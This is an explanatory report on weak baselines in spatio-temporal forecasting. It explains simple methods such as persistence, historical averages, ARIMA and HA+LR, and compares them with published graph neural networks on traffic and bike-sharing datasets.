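# Weak Baselines in Deep-Learning Research: How Simple Methods Compare with Published Spatio-Temporal Models

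## Forecasting tasks, error measures and baselines

Spatio-temporal forecasting predicts future values at many places at once from past values at those places. Examples include vehicle speeds at road detectors, rides from bike-sharing stations and disease cases in the regions of a country. Forecasters long used averages and linear regressions for this. Over the past decade, machine-learning researchers have proposed many deep neural networks for the task, often designed to use connections between places.

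Researchers justify a new network by comparing its errors with those of other methods, called baselines, on the same data. This comparison can mislead if the baselines perform worse than they should, because almost any new network then looks good. Several research groups have rerun published comparisons with well-fitted simple methods and found that the network's lead was often small and sometimes absent.

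### One task in detail

Traffic is the usual test case. Road agencies bury wire loops in highway lanes to detect passing vehicles, and researchers average the resulting speeds or add up the vehicle counts over five-minute windows. In the standard task, a method receives the last twelve readings from every detector, which cover an hour, and predicts the next twelve. Li, Yu and colleagues (2017), in *Diffusion Convolutional Recurrent Neural Network*, prepared a Los Angeles dataset with 207 detectors, so each forecast there uses 12 × 207 = 2,484 numbers to predict another 2,484. Gao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *How Different from the Past?*, write the general case as a function from a T × N × C block of numbers to a T′ × N × C block. N is the number of sensors, T and T′ are the numbers of past and future steps, and C is the number of quantities per sensor, which is one in the benchmarks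 they use. A method's lookback is how much past data it may use, and a forecast's horizon is how far ahead it reaches. The 15-minute horizon is the third of the twelve future steps, and the one-hour horizon is the twelfth.

One long recording supplies thousands of examples, because the 24-step window can slide forward five minutes at a time. Researchers split the recording by date. In the Los Angeles data, which cover 119 days, the first 70% (roughly 83 days) are used for training, the next 10% (12 days) for validation and the last 20% (24 days) for testing. Training sets the model's internal weights. Researchers tune the model by trying several settings, such as the size of the network, and keeping those that work best on the validation days. The test days should stay untouched until the end. A random split would make the test much easier, because two windows that start ten minutes apart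 share 22 of their 24 steps, and one could end up in the training set and the other in the test set.

Two methods are comparable only under the same protocol, which consists of the data, split, inputs, horizons, tuning and error measure. Differences are easy to miss. Networks for this task commonly receive the time of day along with the twelve readings, and some also use the day of the week, as Martin, Heilig and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Critical Audit of Spatiotemporal Forecasting Benchmark Datasets and Models*. A regression on the twelve readings alone gives the same forecast at eight in the morning as at eight at night if the readings match. Li and colleagues report separate errors for the 15-, 30- and 60-minute horizons, while Martin and colleagues average over all twelve steps, so the two papers' figures are not directly comparable.

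### The public datasets

Much of the published work uses a few public datasets, which Martin and colleagues describe as de facto standard benchmarks. All but one of the six below come from PeMS, California's Performance Measurement System. According to the survey *Graph Neural Network for Traffic Forecasting* (2021), PeMS holds raw data from more than 18,000 detector stations. METR-LA and PEMS-BAY, in the versions prepared by Li and colleagues, record speeds. The four numbered datasets, named after California districts, record flow, the count of passing vehicles. *Graph-based Multi-ODE Neural Networks for Spatio-Temporal Traffic Forecasting* (2023) credits their release to Song and colleagues in 2020.

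| Dataset | Quantity | Detectors | Period | Five-minute steps | Training / validation / test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR-LA | speed | 207 | 1 March – 27 June 2012 | 34,272 | 70 / 10 / 20% |
| PEMS-BAY | speed | 325 | 1 January – 30 June 2017 | 52,116 | 70 / 10 / 20% |
| PEMS03 | flow | 358 | 1 September – 30 November 2018 | 26,208 | 60 / 20 / 20% |
| PEMS04 | flow | 307 | 1 January – 28 February 2018 | 16,992 | 60 / 20 / 20% |
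| PEMS07 | flow | 883 | 1 May – 6 August 2017 | 28,224 | 60 / 20 / 20% |
| PEMS08 | flow | 170 | 1 July – 31 August 2016 | 17,856 | 60 / 20 / 20% |

The sizes and splits come from Martin and colleagues. Some of the published dates are inconsistent. For instance, Li and colleagues describe PEMS-BAY as six months of data but give its end date as 31 May. The dates in the table come from *Graph-based Multi-ODE Neural Networks* and *Rethinking Spatio-Temporal Transformer for Traffic Prediction* (2024), and are the ones that match the step counts at 288 steps a day.

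These recordings are short. PEMS04 lasts 59 days, so its training part covers just over five weeks and its test part less than twelve days. A method that averages past Mondays at 8:00 has six Mondays to use, one of which is New Year's Day. A deep network also trains on only one season, and one unusual week in February 2018 could shift every score. A newer dataset, LargeST, covers more than 8,000 sensors over five years, according to the survey *Large Models for Time Series and Spatio-Temporal Data* (2023).

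The task has the same form outside traffic, but the numbers differ. In the Chickenpox dataset, which Martin and colleagues also examine, a method uses four weekly case counts for each of 20 regions to forecast the fifth.

### Recurrent networks and graph networks

A long short-term memory network (LSTM) is a recurrent network. It processes the readings in order, one at a time, and maintains a list of numbers, its state, which it updates at every step. Learned gates set how much of each old number to keep and how much to overwrite. Li and colleagues use a simpler relative, the gated recurrent unit (GRU), whose update fits on a line:

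new state = u × old state + (1 − u) × candidate

The network uses the current reading and the old state to compute the gate u, which lies between 0 and 1, and the candidate state. After the twelfth reading, the state summarizes the past hour, and a second recurrent network uses it to produce twelve forecasts, one at a time. An LSTM can do this for one detector without data from any other.

A graph neural network (GNN) adds data from the other detectors. Each detector is a node, and Li and colleagues connect two nodes when the road distance d between them is below a cutoff. The connection's weight, exp(−d²/σ²), shrinks as d grows, and σ sets how fast. In each layer, a node's new numbers are a learned mixture of its own numbers and a weighted sum of its neighbours' numbers. A second layer brings in the neighbours' neighbours. This mixing handles space but not time, so researchers combine it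 with a method that handles time. Li and colleagues put the mixing inside the GRU update, and others pair it with convolutions over time or with attention.

There is good physical reason to expect links between roads to help with forecasting, because a queue grows backwards from a bottleneck and slow traffic further down the road is therefore an early warning. Li and colleagues argue that downstream traffic affects future speeds more than upstream traffic does. They also argue that distance along the road matters more than distance on the map, since detectors on opposite sides of a highway can be close together and record very different speeds. It is harder to guess how much neighbouring detectors add in practice, because some of the information they provide may already be in a detector's own readings from the last hour or in its usual pattern for that time of the week.

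### Measuring the error

Three measures recur, all built from the miss, the gap between forecast and true value. Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the misses. Root mean squared error (RMSE) squares them, averages the squares and takes the square root. Mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) divides each miss by the true value before averaging. Here are four invented speed readings in miles per hour:

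| | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 | Reading 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True speed | 60 | 50 | 40 | 20 |
| Forecast | 57 | 52 | 44 | 25 |
| Miss | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |

- MAE = (3 + 2 + 4 + 5) / 4 = 3.5 mph
- RMSE = √((9 + 4 + 16 + 25) / 4) = √13.5 ≈ 3.67 mph
- MAPE = (5% + 4% + 10% + 25%) / 4 = 11%

More than half of the percentage error comes from the fourth reading, because the true speed there was low. At a bike station with no rides in an hour, the percentage error is undefined because the true value is zero. *Exploring Progress in Multivariate Time Series Forecasting* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) therefore also reports a weighted version, the sum of the misses divided by the sum of the true values, which gives 14/170 or about 8% here. *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* instead argues for the mean absolute scaled error, which divides a method's error by that of a naive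 forecast on the training data and so builds a baseline into the measure.

MAE and RMSE can rank two methods differently. Suppose method A makes errors of 3, 3, 3 and 3 on four readings, and method B makes errors of 1, 1, 1 and 7. B has the lower MAE (2.5 against 3), but A has the lower RMSE (3 against √13 ≈ 3.61). This can happen because RMSE² equals MAE² plus the variance of the absolute errors, an identity given in *Mean absolute error and root mean square error*, a paper on ocean forecasts. For B the sum is 6.25 + 6.75 = 13, and for A it is 9 + 0 = 9. Hodson (2022), in *Root-mean-square error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE)*, concludes that neither measure is inherently better. RMSE suits errors that follow a normal distribution, and MAE suits errors that follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails.

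The choice between MAE and RMSE can slightly favour either simple or deep methods. Minimising MAE leads to forecasts of the median and minimising RMSE to forecasts of the mean, as the textbook section *Evaluating forecast accuracy* explains. According to Shao and colleagues, most neural networks for traffic forecasting are trained on MAE, whereas ordinary linear regression minimises squared error. A comparison on MAE alone should therefore somewhat favour the neural network, so it is worth checking RMSE as well.

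Missing values also affect the measured error. Li and colleagues count 6,519,002 observed values in METR-LA out of a possible 34,272 × 207 = 7,094,304, so about 8% are missing. They exclude the missing values when calculating the error. If a file stores missing values as zeros and the scoring code treats those zeros as real speeds, a sensible forecast of 60 mph is scored as an error of 60 mph.

### Baselines and the claims they support

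A baseline is the method researchers compare a new model against. It may be a naive forecast, a tuned statistical method or an earlier deep model, and how much it means to outperform the baseline depends on which kind it is.

Naive forecasts involve no fitted model. Persistence repeats the last observed value, and the historical average (HA) takes the mean of past values for the same time of day and day of the week. HA can forecast traffic well because, as Rodrigues (2022) points out in *On the importance of stationarity, strong baselines and benchmarks*, an area's roads are usually about as busy at eight o'clock on one Monday morning as on the next. A model that beats both has learned something beyond the latest reading and the calendar, but this is a minimum requirement and gives little evidence that the task needs a deep network.

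Tuned statistical methods, mostly linear regressions on recent values, are harder to beat. Martin and colleagues fit a separate regression on the last twelve readings for each detector and horizon, or 2,484 regressions for METR-LA, and use validation data to choose how strongly to penalize large coefficients. Comparing a network with such a method is the relevant test of whether the network's added complexity improves its forecasts. If the network does better with the same inputs, the data probably contain nonlinear patterns or links between places that the regressions cannot express.

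When a new deep model beats an earlier one, the result supports only the claim that the new model is more accurate under the protocol used. It does not show that either model was needed, because the earlier one may be no better than a regression. It also does not show what caused the gain. Moretti, Marisca and colleagues (2026) argue in *Current Benchmarking Hinders Real Progress in Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting* that when two complex architectures differ in many respects at once, comparing them cannot show which component caused the difference.

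The original results of Li and colleagues show how much the choice of baseline matters. At a horizon of one hour on METR-LA, their network had an MAE of 3.60, which was 48% below their ARIMA model (a classical statistical method that combines past values with past forecast errors), 18% below their LSTM and 13% below the historical average. The historical average, a naive forecast, was therefore the strongest of the three baselines. When a statistical method loses to a plain average, its settings should be checked, and this ARIMA model used only three past readings and one past error. The
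 result does not prove that the model was badly run, since recent readings lose much of their value over an hour.

This report takes the term "weak baseline" from *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024), which studies software that solves the equations of fluid flow. The paper calls a comparison fair when it neither overestimates nor underestimates either method, and a baseline weak when the comparison underestimates it. The term also covers choosing an inefficient method when a much better one exists. For forecasting, a narrower definition is useful, in which a baseline is weak when it performs worse than the same kind of method readily could, for example because it received one past reading when twelve were available, or because nobody tuned it.

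A poorly tuned baseline can inflate the improvement reported for a new model. Suppose the model has an error of 18 vehicles per five minutes and the baseline has an error of 27. The reported improvement is (27 − 18) / 27 = 33%. If an afternoon of tuning would have lowered the baseline's error to 20, the same forecasts would show an improvement of only (20 − 18) / 20 = 10%.

A baseline is weak if it is badly implemented or tuned, however simple or complex the method. A deep network trained with the wrong learning rate is therefore a weak baseline, while a simple historical average computed correctly over all the training weeks is not, even if its error is large.

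## How the simple forecasting methods work

Simple forecasting methods use a node's readings from the last hour, its usual readings at that time of the week, or both. Persistence and autoregression use the recent readings, and the historical average uses the weekly pattern. HA+LR, the combination that Rodrigues tested against published deep models, uses both.

The formulas below all use one invented example. On a Monday morning, a road detector counts 84 vehicles in the five minutes to 7:55 and 90 in the five minutes to 8:00. On Mondays in the training data, it counted an average of 100 at 7:55, 110 at 8:00, 118 at 8:05 and 80 at 9:00. Traffic this morning is lighter than usual, but it is rising as it normally does. The latest reading, 90, is y(t), and ŷ(t+k) is the forecast for k steps later.

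### Persistence and the historical average

Persistence repeats the last reading:

ŷ(t+k) = y(t)

Persistence forecasts 90 for 8:05 and every later time. It needs only one reading and has no fitted parameters. According to OTexts' *ARIMA models*, a chapter of an online forecasting textbook, this is the right forecast for a random walk, a series whose next change is unpredictable and equally likely to be up or down. Few series behave like that. *Dynamic Energy Management* (2019) describes a constant forecast as rarely good unless the series changes very slowly. Persistence does badly when values rise or fall predictably within the horizon, as in a rush hour. It also does badly on noisy counts, because the forecast includes all the random error in the latest reading. If a bike station that averages one ride an hour happens to have four, persistence forecasts four for the next hour.

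The historical average ignores today's readings:

ŷ(t+k) = a(t+k)

Here a(t+k) is the training average for the slot of the week at time t+k. The forecasts are 118 for 8:05 and 80 for 9:00. The method stores one average per node for each five-minute slot of the week, or 7 × 288 = 2,016 averages per node, but computing them takes only addition and division.

These averages are imprecise in short recordings. On PEMS04, each comes from about five readings. If readings in a slot vary independently around their true mean with variance σ², an average of five has an error variance of σ²/5, which raises the mean squared error of the forecast by 20%. The historical average also fails on days that differ from the usual pattern, for example because of an accident or heavy snow, and on data with a trend, such as demand for a bike-sharing service that is gaining users.

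### Autoregression and ARIMA

An autoregression of order p, or AR(p), forecasts the next value as a constant plus a weighted sum of the last p values:

ŷ(t+1) = c + φ₁y(t) + φ₂y(t−1) + … + φₚy(t−p+1)

Least squares finds the constant and weights with the smallest squared error on the training data, so an AR(12) has 13 fitted numbers per node. If an AR(2) for the detector has c = 3, φ₁ = 1.1 and φ₂ = −0.15, its forecast for 8:05 is 3 + 1.1 × 90 − 0.15 × 84 = 89.4. Persistence is the special case with φ₁ = 1 and everything else zero, and weights of 2 and −1 would extend the straight line through the last two readings. The regression can therefore follow a short trend or average out noise, whichever gave the smaller error in training.

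There are two ways to forecast further ahead. The first uses the forecast of 89.4 in place of the missing 8:05 reading, which gives 3 + 1.1 × 89.4 − 0.15 × 90 = 87.8 for 8:10, and repeats the step for later times. The second, which Martin and colleagues use, fits a separate regression for each horizon and takes 12 × 13 = 156 fitted numbers per node. They penalise large weights because consecutive readings are so similar that plain least squares can offset a huge positive weight with a huge negative one.

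The main weakness of autoregression on traffic is that it ignores the time of day. In the example, repeated forecasts fall to 75 by 9:00 and continue towards c / (1 − φ₁ − φ₂) = 60, the detector's mean over all hours of the day. A linear formula also handles abrupt changes poorly, such as when dense traffic breaks down into a queue.

ARIMA extends autoregression in two ways. It can model changes between readings instead of the readings themselves, which is called differencing, and it can use its own recent forecast errors. With y′ for the series after d rounds of differencing and e for past errors, an ARIMA(p, d, q) forecast is

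ŷ′(t+1) = c + φ₁y′(t) + … + φₚy′(t−p+1) + θ₁e(t) + … + θ_q e(t−q+1)

An ARIMA(1,1,1) without a constant forecasts the next change from the last change and the last forecast error. Suppose φ₁ = 0.5 and θ₁ = −0.25. The last change was 90 − 84 = 6. If the model had forecast 86 for 8:00, its last error was 90 − 86 = 4. The forecast change is then 0.5 × 6 − 0.25 × 4 = 2, and the forecast is 92. An ARIMA model has p + q weights per node and sometimes a constant. Persistence is an ARIMA(0,1,0) and an AR(12) is an ARIMA(12,0,0), so a reader who sees "ARIMA" in a results table needs p, d and q to identify the model.

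Software can choose these three numbers. The procedure in OTexts sets d with statistical tests, then searches for the p and q that score best on a criterion that rewards fit and penalises extra parameters. Martin and colleagues also limit p + d to the length of the input window, so that the formula uses no readings older than those the neural networks receive.

Standard ARIMA does not use the time of day as an input. The seasonal version was designed for short periods, such as 12 steps for monthly data or 4 for quarterly data. OTexts' *Dynamic harmonic regression* warns that the R functions it describes usually run out of memory when the period is longer than about 200 steps. Five-minute data have a daily period of 288 steps and a weekly period of 2,016.

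### Fourier terms for the time of day

Fourier terms avoid this problem by describing the daily pattern as a sum of waves. With s for the number of five-minute steps since midnight, K pairs of waves add up to

Σ [αⱼ sin(2πjs/288) + βⱼ cos(2πjs/288)], for j = 1 to K

Adding this sum to an AR(12) gives 13 + 2K fitted numbers per node. A smaller example is an AR(1) with one sine-cosine pair, where c = 12, φ₁ = 0.8, α₁ = 10 and β₁ = −6. The time 8:05 is step 97, or 121.25 degrees around the daily circle, where the sine is 0.855 and the cosine is −0.519. If the previous reading was 90, the forecast for 8:05 is 12 + 0.8 × 90 + 10 × 0.855 − 6 × (−0.519) = 95.7.

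A single pair produces one smooth hump a day, which is too crude for a rush hour. In the example, the forecast rises to about 115 at 9:00, by which time the average Monday has fallen to 80. More pairs allow sharper peaks, since the shortest of K waves lasts 24/K hours. OTexts' *Complex seasonality* fits five-minute counts of calls to a bank with ten daily pairs and five weekly ones. Some of these overlap, which leaves 28 wave coefficients, compared with 845 averages if each five-minute slot in the bank's five-day week had its own. With so few coefficients, each one draws on the whole recording and is less noisy. However, the method assumes that the pattern is smooth and does not change over the recording.

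Martin and colleagues use only daily waves for traffic because the networks they train receive the time of day but not the day of the week. Their regressions therefore apply the same curve to every day of the week. The waves still lowered the error of AR(12) on all six traffic datasets. A separate coefficient for each quarter-hour of the day worked about equally well.

### Building HA+LR

Rodrigues's method removes the weekly pattern before fitting the regression:

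1. Use the training data to compute the weekly average a(t) for each node, counting holidays as Sundays. Where a dataset has separate validation days, Rodrigues includes them in the average.
2. Subtract the average from each reading to get the deviation, r(t) = y(t) − a(t).
3. Fit a linear regression that predicts r(t) from the last h deviations, r(t−1) to r(t−h). This is an autoregression of order h on the deviations.
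4. Forecast the next deviation and add the average for that time back: ŷ(t+1) = a(t+1) + r̂(t+1).

In the example, the deviations are 84 − 100 = −16 at 7:55 and 90 − 110 = −20 at 8:00. With h = 2 and weights of 0.7 on the latest deviation and 0.2 on the one before, the predicted deviation at 8:05 is 0.7 × (−20) + 0.2 × (−16) = −17.2, so the forecast is 118 − 17.2 = 100.8. By the twelfth step, at 9:00, the predicted deviation has shrunk to −6.8, and the forecast is 80 − 6.8 = 73.2.

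| Method, with the invented weights above | Forecast for 8:05 | Forecast for 9:00 |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 90 | 90 |
| Historical average | 118 | 80 |
| AR(2) | 89.4 | 75.1 |
| ARIMA(1,1,1) | 92 | 94 |
| AR(1) with one Fourier pair | 95.7 | 115.4 |
| HA+LR with h = 2 | 100.8 | 73.2 |

With h = 12, HA+LR uses 2,016 averages and at most 13 regression coefficients per node. Rodrigues reports that it takes seconds to compute and needs no tuning.

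The formula can also be rearranged to show how close HA+LR is to ordinary autoregression:

ŷ(t+1) = [a(t+1) − 0.7a(t) − 0.2a(t−1)] + 0.7y(t) + 0.2y(t−1)

The bracket equals 118 − 77 − 20 = 21, and 21 + 63 + 16.8 = 100.8, as before. So HA+LR is an autoregression whose constant changes with the time of the week. Fourier terms also make the constant vary, but along a smooth curve.

Subtracting the average first brings the series closer to stationary. A series is stationary if its statistical properties, such as its mean and spread, do not change over time. Traffic counts are far from stationary, since 90 vehicles is a quiet reading at 8:00 but would be a very busy one at 3:00. A linear regression applies the same weights at all hours, so it suits a series that behaves the same way at all hours. Because travel largely repeats from week to week, subtracting the weekly average removes much of the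 dependence on time. After the subtraction, a value of −20 means 20 fewer vehicles than usual, whatever the hour.

Rodrigues notes that this brings the series closer to stationary but does not guarantee that it is stationary. For example, deviations may still be larger in the rush hour than at night. He also tried dividing each deviation by the standard deviation for its time slot and saw no significant improvement. For data with a trend, he suggests also removing the trend, or subtracting the value from the same time in the previous season instead of the average.

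### Why the best method depends on the horizon

Suppose that the deviations are stationary with variance σ², that the weekly averages are accurate, and that ρ is the correlation between deviations k steps apart. The mean squared errors at horizon k are then:

- Historical average: σ², because it misses by the whole deviation.
- Persistence: 2σ²(1 − ρ) + D, where D is the mean squared change in the weekly average over k steps.
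- Weekly average plus ρ times the last deviation: σ²(1 − ρ²).

The last of these is HA+LR with h = 1 and the best weight for that horizon. The table gives the errors in units of σ² and omits D, which only makes persistence worse.

| Correlation ρ | Historical average | Persistence | HA+LR, h = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.80 | 0.99 |

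Five minutes ahead, ρ is close to 1 and the weekly average has barely moved, so persistence is hard to beat. As the horizon lengthens, the latest deviation becomes a weaker predictor, and persistence eventually does worse than the historical average. HA+LR keeps nearly all of the latest deviation at short horizons and almost none at long ones. With the ideal weight, its error is never larger than that of either simpler method. Rodrigues's results follow this pattern. The historical average has the same error at every horizon, while the HA+LR error starts lower and rises towards it.

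For decades, weather and climate forecasters have combined persistence with the historical average, which they call climatology. *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference* (Murphy, 1992) considers all three as standards for judging forecasts. Barnston et al. (2010) describe a climate forecasting system that takes last month's deviation in sea temperature, shrinks it and adds it to the seasonal norm. The deviation fades to about 37% of its original size in three months.

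HA+LR still cannot anticipate an accident that happens after the last reading, and its forecast does not account for a queue at the next detector. *Paloma* (2026) shows series whose peaks vary greatly in height from one cycle to the next, and argues that a simple predictor misses structure in what remains after the pattern is subtracted. Several deep models keep the subtraction and replace one of the other parts. *CycleNet* (2024) learns the repeating cycle during training, together with a linear layer or small network that forecasts the deviations. *ReCycle* (2024) averages recent cycles and forecasts the deviations with a transformer, the kind of network behind modern language models. If the transformer cannot improve on the average, it can output zero, which leaves the average as the forecast.

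### Persistence and human motion

Persistence beat neural networks in a well-known case from human motion prediction. *On human motion prediction using recurrent neural networks* (Martinez, Black and Romero, 2017) tested three published recurrent networks on recordings of actors walking, eating, smoking and holding discussions. The networks predicted joint angles over the next 400 milliseconds. The persistence baseline repeated the last observed pose, without modelling motion.

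The frozen pose had a lower error than all three networks for all four activities and at every horizon tested. For walking, its error was 0.39 at 80 milliseconds, against 0.77 for the best network, and 1.15 against 1.30 at 400 milliseconds. Earlier papers on these networks had not included this baseline. Martinez and colleagues traced the networks' higher error to a visible jump between the last observed pose and the first predicted one. A body moves little in 80 milliseconds, so a network that reproduces the current pose imprecisely starts with a larger error than the frozen pose.

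They then built a simpler recurrent network that predicts the change from the previous pose, so an output of zero means no movement. Trained on all activities together, it lowered the walking errors to 0.28 and 0.81. The frozen pose still had lower errors for smoking, and equal or slightly lower errors for discussions.

*Predicting Long-Term Skeletal Motions by a Spatio-Temporal Hierarchical Recurrent Network* (2019) confirmed that the frozen pose beat the three older networks. Newer networks have since beaten it, but by very different margins. *PVRED* (2019) reports an error of 0.47 for walking at 560 milliseconds, compared with 1.10 for the frozen pose. For jumping at one second, the errors are 1.75 and 1.77. *3D Skeleton-based Human Motion Prediction with Manifold-Aware GAN* (2022) still lists the frozen pose beside the newer models.

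### STID, a small network without a graph

The regressions above have separate weights or averages for each node, so two detectors with the same readings over the last hour can get different forecasts. A neural network usually shares its weights across nodes, so if it receives only those twelve readings, it must give both detectors the same forecast. In *Spatial-Temporal Identity*, Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) show two detectors with very similar readings over one window and different readings afterwards. They show the same problem for one detector at two different times. Citing earlier work, they argue that graph networks succeed largely because mixing in neighbours' readings helps to distinguish such nodes.

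Their own model, STID, supplies the missing information directly. A linear layer turns a node's twelve readings into 32 numbers. The model then attaches three learned labels of 32 numbers each, one for the node, one for the time of day and one for the day of the week. This gives a list z of 128 numbers, which passes through three layers of the form

new z = z + W₂ · f(W₁ · z)

W₁ and W₂ are learned weights, f is a simple nonlinear function, and the formula omits constants. A final linear layer turns z into twelve forecasts. The labels start as random numbers, and training adjusts them along with the weights to reduce the MAE. After training on PEMS08, the labels for neighbouring times of day were similar, as were those for the five weekdays, but the weekend labels were very different.

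STID is smaller than HA+LR. On PEMS04, it has about 120,000 parameters if all its inner layers are 128 numbers wide, while the historical average in HA+LR stores 307 × 2,016 = 618,912 values. STID is smaller because the nodes share most of its parameters, and only 32 belong to any one node.

When Shao and colleagues removed STID's labels one at a time on PEMS04, the error rose each time, and it rose most without the node label. With all three labels, STID had lower errors than the graph networks in most of their comparisons. Like HA+LR, STID forecasts a node from that node's recent readings, its identity and the time of the week, without current readings from other nodes. Unlike HA+LR, it can learn nonlinear patterns, such as a drop in traffic fading faster at noon than in the rush hour. If a graph network beats only a linear regression, the gain may therefore come from nonlinearity alone.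 Beating a well-tuned STID is better evidence that readings from neighbouring nodes help.

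## A rerun of published transport models on nine datasets

Rodrigues compared HA+LR with deep models from eight publications, using the datasets and code released with them. The forecasts cover highway speeds, traffic volumes, taxi speeds and shared-bike trips. HA+LR had the lower error in 24 of 57 comparisons with a publication's own model. The two errors were within 5% of each other in 25 of the 57.

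### Selecting and rerunning the models

Rodrigues searched leading journals and conferences for recent transport forecasting papers with public data and code. He found eight, dated 2018 to 2022, which supplied nine datasets. He reran each paper's own model and copied the published scores of the other methods, marking each copied row with an asterisk. His tables have 65 rows besides those for HA and HA+LR, which he computed himself, and he copied 53 of the 65. He evaluated HA+LR using each paper's test data, horizons and error measures.

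Most of the rerun models are graph networks. DCRNN is the recurrent graph network of Li and colleagues. Yu, Yin and Zhu (2017), in *Spatio-Temporal Graph Convolutional Networks*, replaced the recurrent part with convolutions over time. Their model, STGCN, trained on data from 228 detectors in four and a half minutes, compared with 64 minutes for a recurrent graph network. Lee and Rhee's *DDP-GCN* (2019) connects roads by direction as well as distance. CCRNN, from Ye and colleagues' *Coupled Layer-wise Graph Convolution for Transportation Demand Prediction* (2020), learns the connections between bike stations from the data. Zhao and colleagues tested their *T-GCN* (2018) on road speeds derived from taxi trajectories in Shenzhen. The Seattle models instead combine an LSTM with matrix factorisation, a technique for filling gaps in incomplete data.

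The table gives the errors of each publication's own model and of HA+LR, with horizons in order. PEMS04 appears as PeMSD4 in Rodrigues's paper.

| Dataset | Own model | Horizons | MAE, own model | MAE, HA+LR | RMSE, own model | RMSE, HA+LR | HA+LR wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PeMSD7(M), speed | STGCN | 15 / 30 / 45 min | 2.25 / 3.03 / 3.57 | 2.48 / 3.13 / 3.45 | 4.04 / 5.70 / 6.77 | 4.22 / 5.50 / 6.10 | 4 of 9 |
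| Urban1 (Seoul), speed | DDP-GCN | 30 / 45 / 60 min | 3.00 / 3.00 / 2.99 | 3.04 / 3.10 / 3.13 | 4.45 / 4.45 / 4.47 | 4.60 / 4.67 / 4.71 | 1 of 9 |
| NYC Citi Bike, pickups and dropoffs | CCRNN | mean of 12 half-hour steps | 1.740 | 1.738 | 2.838 | 2.758 | 2 of 2 |
| PEMS04, volume | STG-NCDE | mean of 12 five-minute steps | 19.21 | 20.03 | 31.09 | 32.73 | 0 of 3 |
| SZ-taxi, speed | T-GCN | 15 / 30 / 45 / 60 min | 4.517 / 4.572 / 4.621 / 4.671 | 3.464 / 3.507 / 3.534 / 3.554 | 5.997 / 6.034 / 6.064 / 6.100 | 4.998 / 5.057 / 5.091 / 5.115 | 8 of 8 |
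| METR-LA, speed | DCRNN | 15 / 30 / 60 min | 2.77 / 3.15 / 3.60 | 3.28 / 3.68 / 4.02 | 5.38 / 6.45 / 7.59 | 5.71 / 6.60 / 7.32 | 1 of 9 |
| PEMS-BAY, speed | DCRNN | 15 / 30 / 60 min | 1.38 / 1.74 / 2.07 | 1.54 / 1.91 / 2.22 | 2.95 / 3.97 / 4.74 | 2.93 / 3.83 / 4.45 | 3 of 9 |
| NYC bike in- and outflows | 3DGCN | 1 / 2 / 3 hours | 4.81 / 5.61 / 6.99 | 5.10 / 5.45 / 5.56 | 7.76 / 9.49 / 11.74 | 8.72 / 9.69 / 10.04 | 3 of 6 |
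| Seattle, speed | LSTM-ReMF | 5 min | – | – | 4.42 | 3.95 | 2 of 2 |

The last column also counts MAPE, which Rodrigues reports for six of the datasets. If a paper proposed several variants, the table uses the one with the lowest errors overall.

### Wins and losses by dataset

HA+LR won every comparison on three datasets, none on PEMS04, and some on each of the other five. It won 24 of the 57 comparisons, or 42%, but this percentage depends on how many horizons and measures each publication reported. If every dataset counts equally, HA+LR won 50%. Eight of the wins came on SZ-taxi, where the released code did not reproduce the published scores, so Rodrigues used the scores from his own run. Without SZ-taxi, HA+LR won 16 of 49, or 33%.

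The three clean sweeps vary in strength as evidence. On the Citi Bike pickups and dropoffs, the two MAEs differ by only 0.002 trips, which is practically a tie. The plain historical average had a lower MAE than either, at 1.726, but its RMSE of 2.871 was the highest of the three. These forecasts reach up to six hours ahead, so it is not surprising that the last few readings add little to the weekly pattern.

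On Seattle, HA+LR reduced the RMSE by 11% and the MAPE from 7.64% to 5.5%. Those are large margins, but the original researchers were mainly interested in missing data, and Rodrigues used their scores for complete data. The horizon is also only five minutes. The historical average alone had an RMSE of 9.82, so almost all of the accuracy of HA+LR comes from the latest readings. Rodrigues did not include persistence, which would be the natural check at such a short horizon.

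The margin was widest on SZ-taxi, where the MAE of HA+LR was about 23% below that of T-GCN at every horizon. At one hour, T-GCN's MAE (4.671) was slightly worse than even that of the historical average (4.630). The HA+LR error hardly increased between 15 minutes and an hour, which suggests that deviations from the weekly pattern last a long time in these data. One possible reason is that the data contain many zeros, and a road with a zero recorded now may well have a zero recorded an hour later. A regression can easily exploit this pattern, but doing so has little to do with forecasting traffic.

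On PEMS04, the MAE of HA+LR was 0.82 vehicles per five minutes (4.3%) higher than that of STG-NCDE, the newest model in the table. Of the 19 published methods Rodrigues lists for this dataset, HA+LR had a lower MAE than 16, including 14 neural networks, and a lower MAPE and RMSE than 15. The gap between HA+LR and STG-NCDE is still larger than the usual improvement from one network to the next. STG-NCDE improved on the next-best model, Z-GCNETs, by 1.5%. *Graph Neural Rough Differential Equations for Traffic Forecasting* (2023) reports that a later model, STG-NRDE, improved on STG-NCDE, for example by lowering the MAE from 2.68 to 2.66 on PeMSD7(M).

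METR-LA is the clearest success for a deep model. HA+LR's MAE was 18% higher than DCRNN's at 15 minutes and still 12% higher at one hour. Li and colleagues describe Los Angeles as the harder of their two datasets because of its complicated traffic conditions. If congestion there often departs from the weekly pattern, readings from neighbouring detectors can improve a forecast more.

### Longer horizons favour HA+LR

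The following counts group the comparisons by measure and horizon. The horizon rows use only the six datasets for which Rodrigues reports several horizons.

| Comparisons counted | HA+LR wins, nine datasets | HA+LR wins, without SZ-taxi |
|---|---|---|
| All | 24 of 57 | 16 of 49 |
| Shortest horizon | 4 of 16 | 2 of 14 |
| Longest horizon | 9 of 16 | 7 of 14 |
| RMSE | 13 of 22 | 9 of 18 |
| MAE | 8 of 21 | 4 of 17 |
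| MAPE | 3 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

HA+LR did better relative to the published models as the horizon grew. On the NYC bike flows, its MAE was 6% above 3DGCN's at one hour and 20% below it at three hours. On PeMSD7(M), its MAE went from 10% above STGCN's at 15 minutes to 3% below it at 45 minutes. DCRNN had a lower MAE than HA+LR throughout on both of its datasets, but on PEMS-BAY HA+LR had the lower RMSE, by under 1% at 15 minutes and by 6% at one hour.

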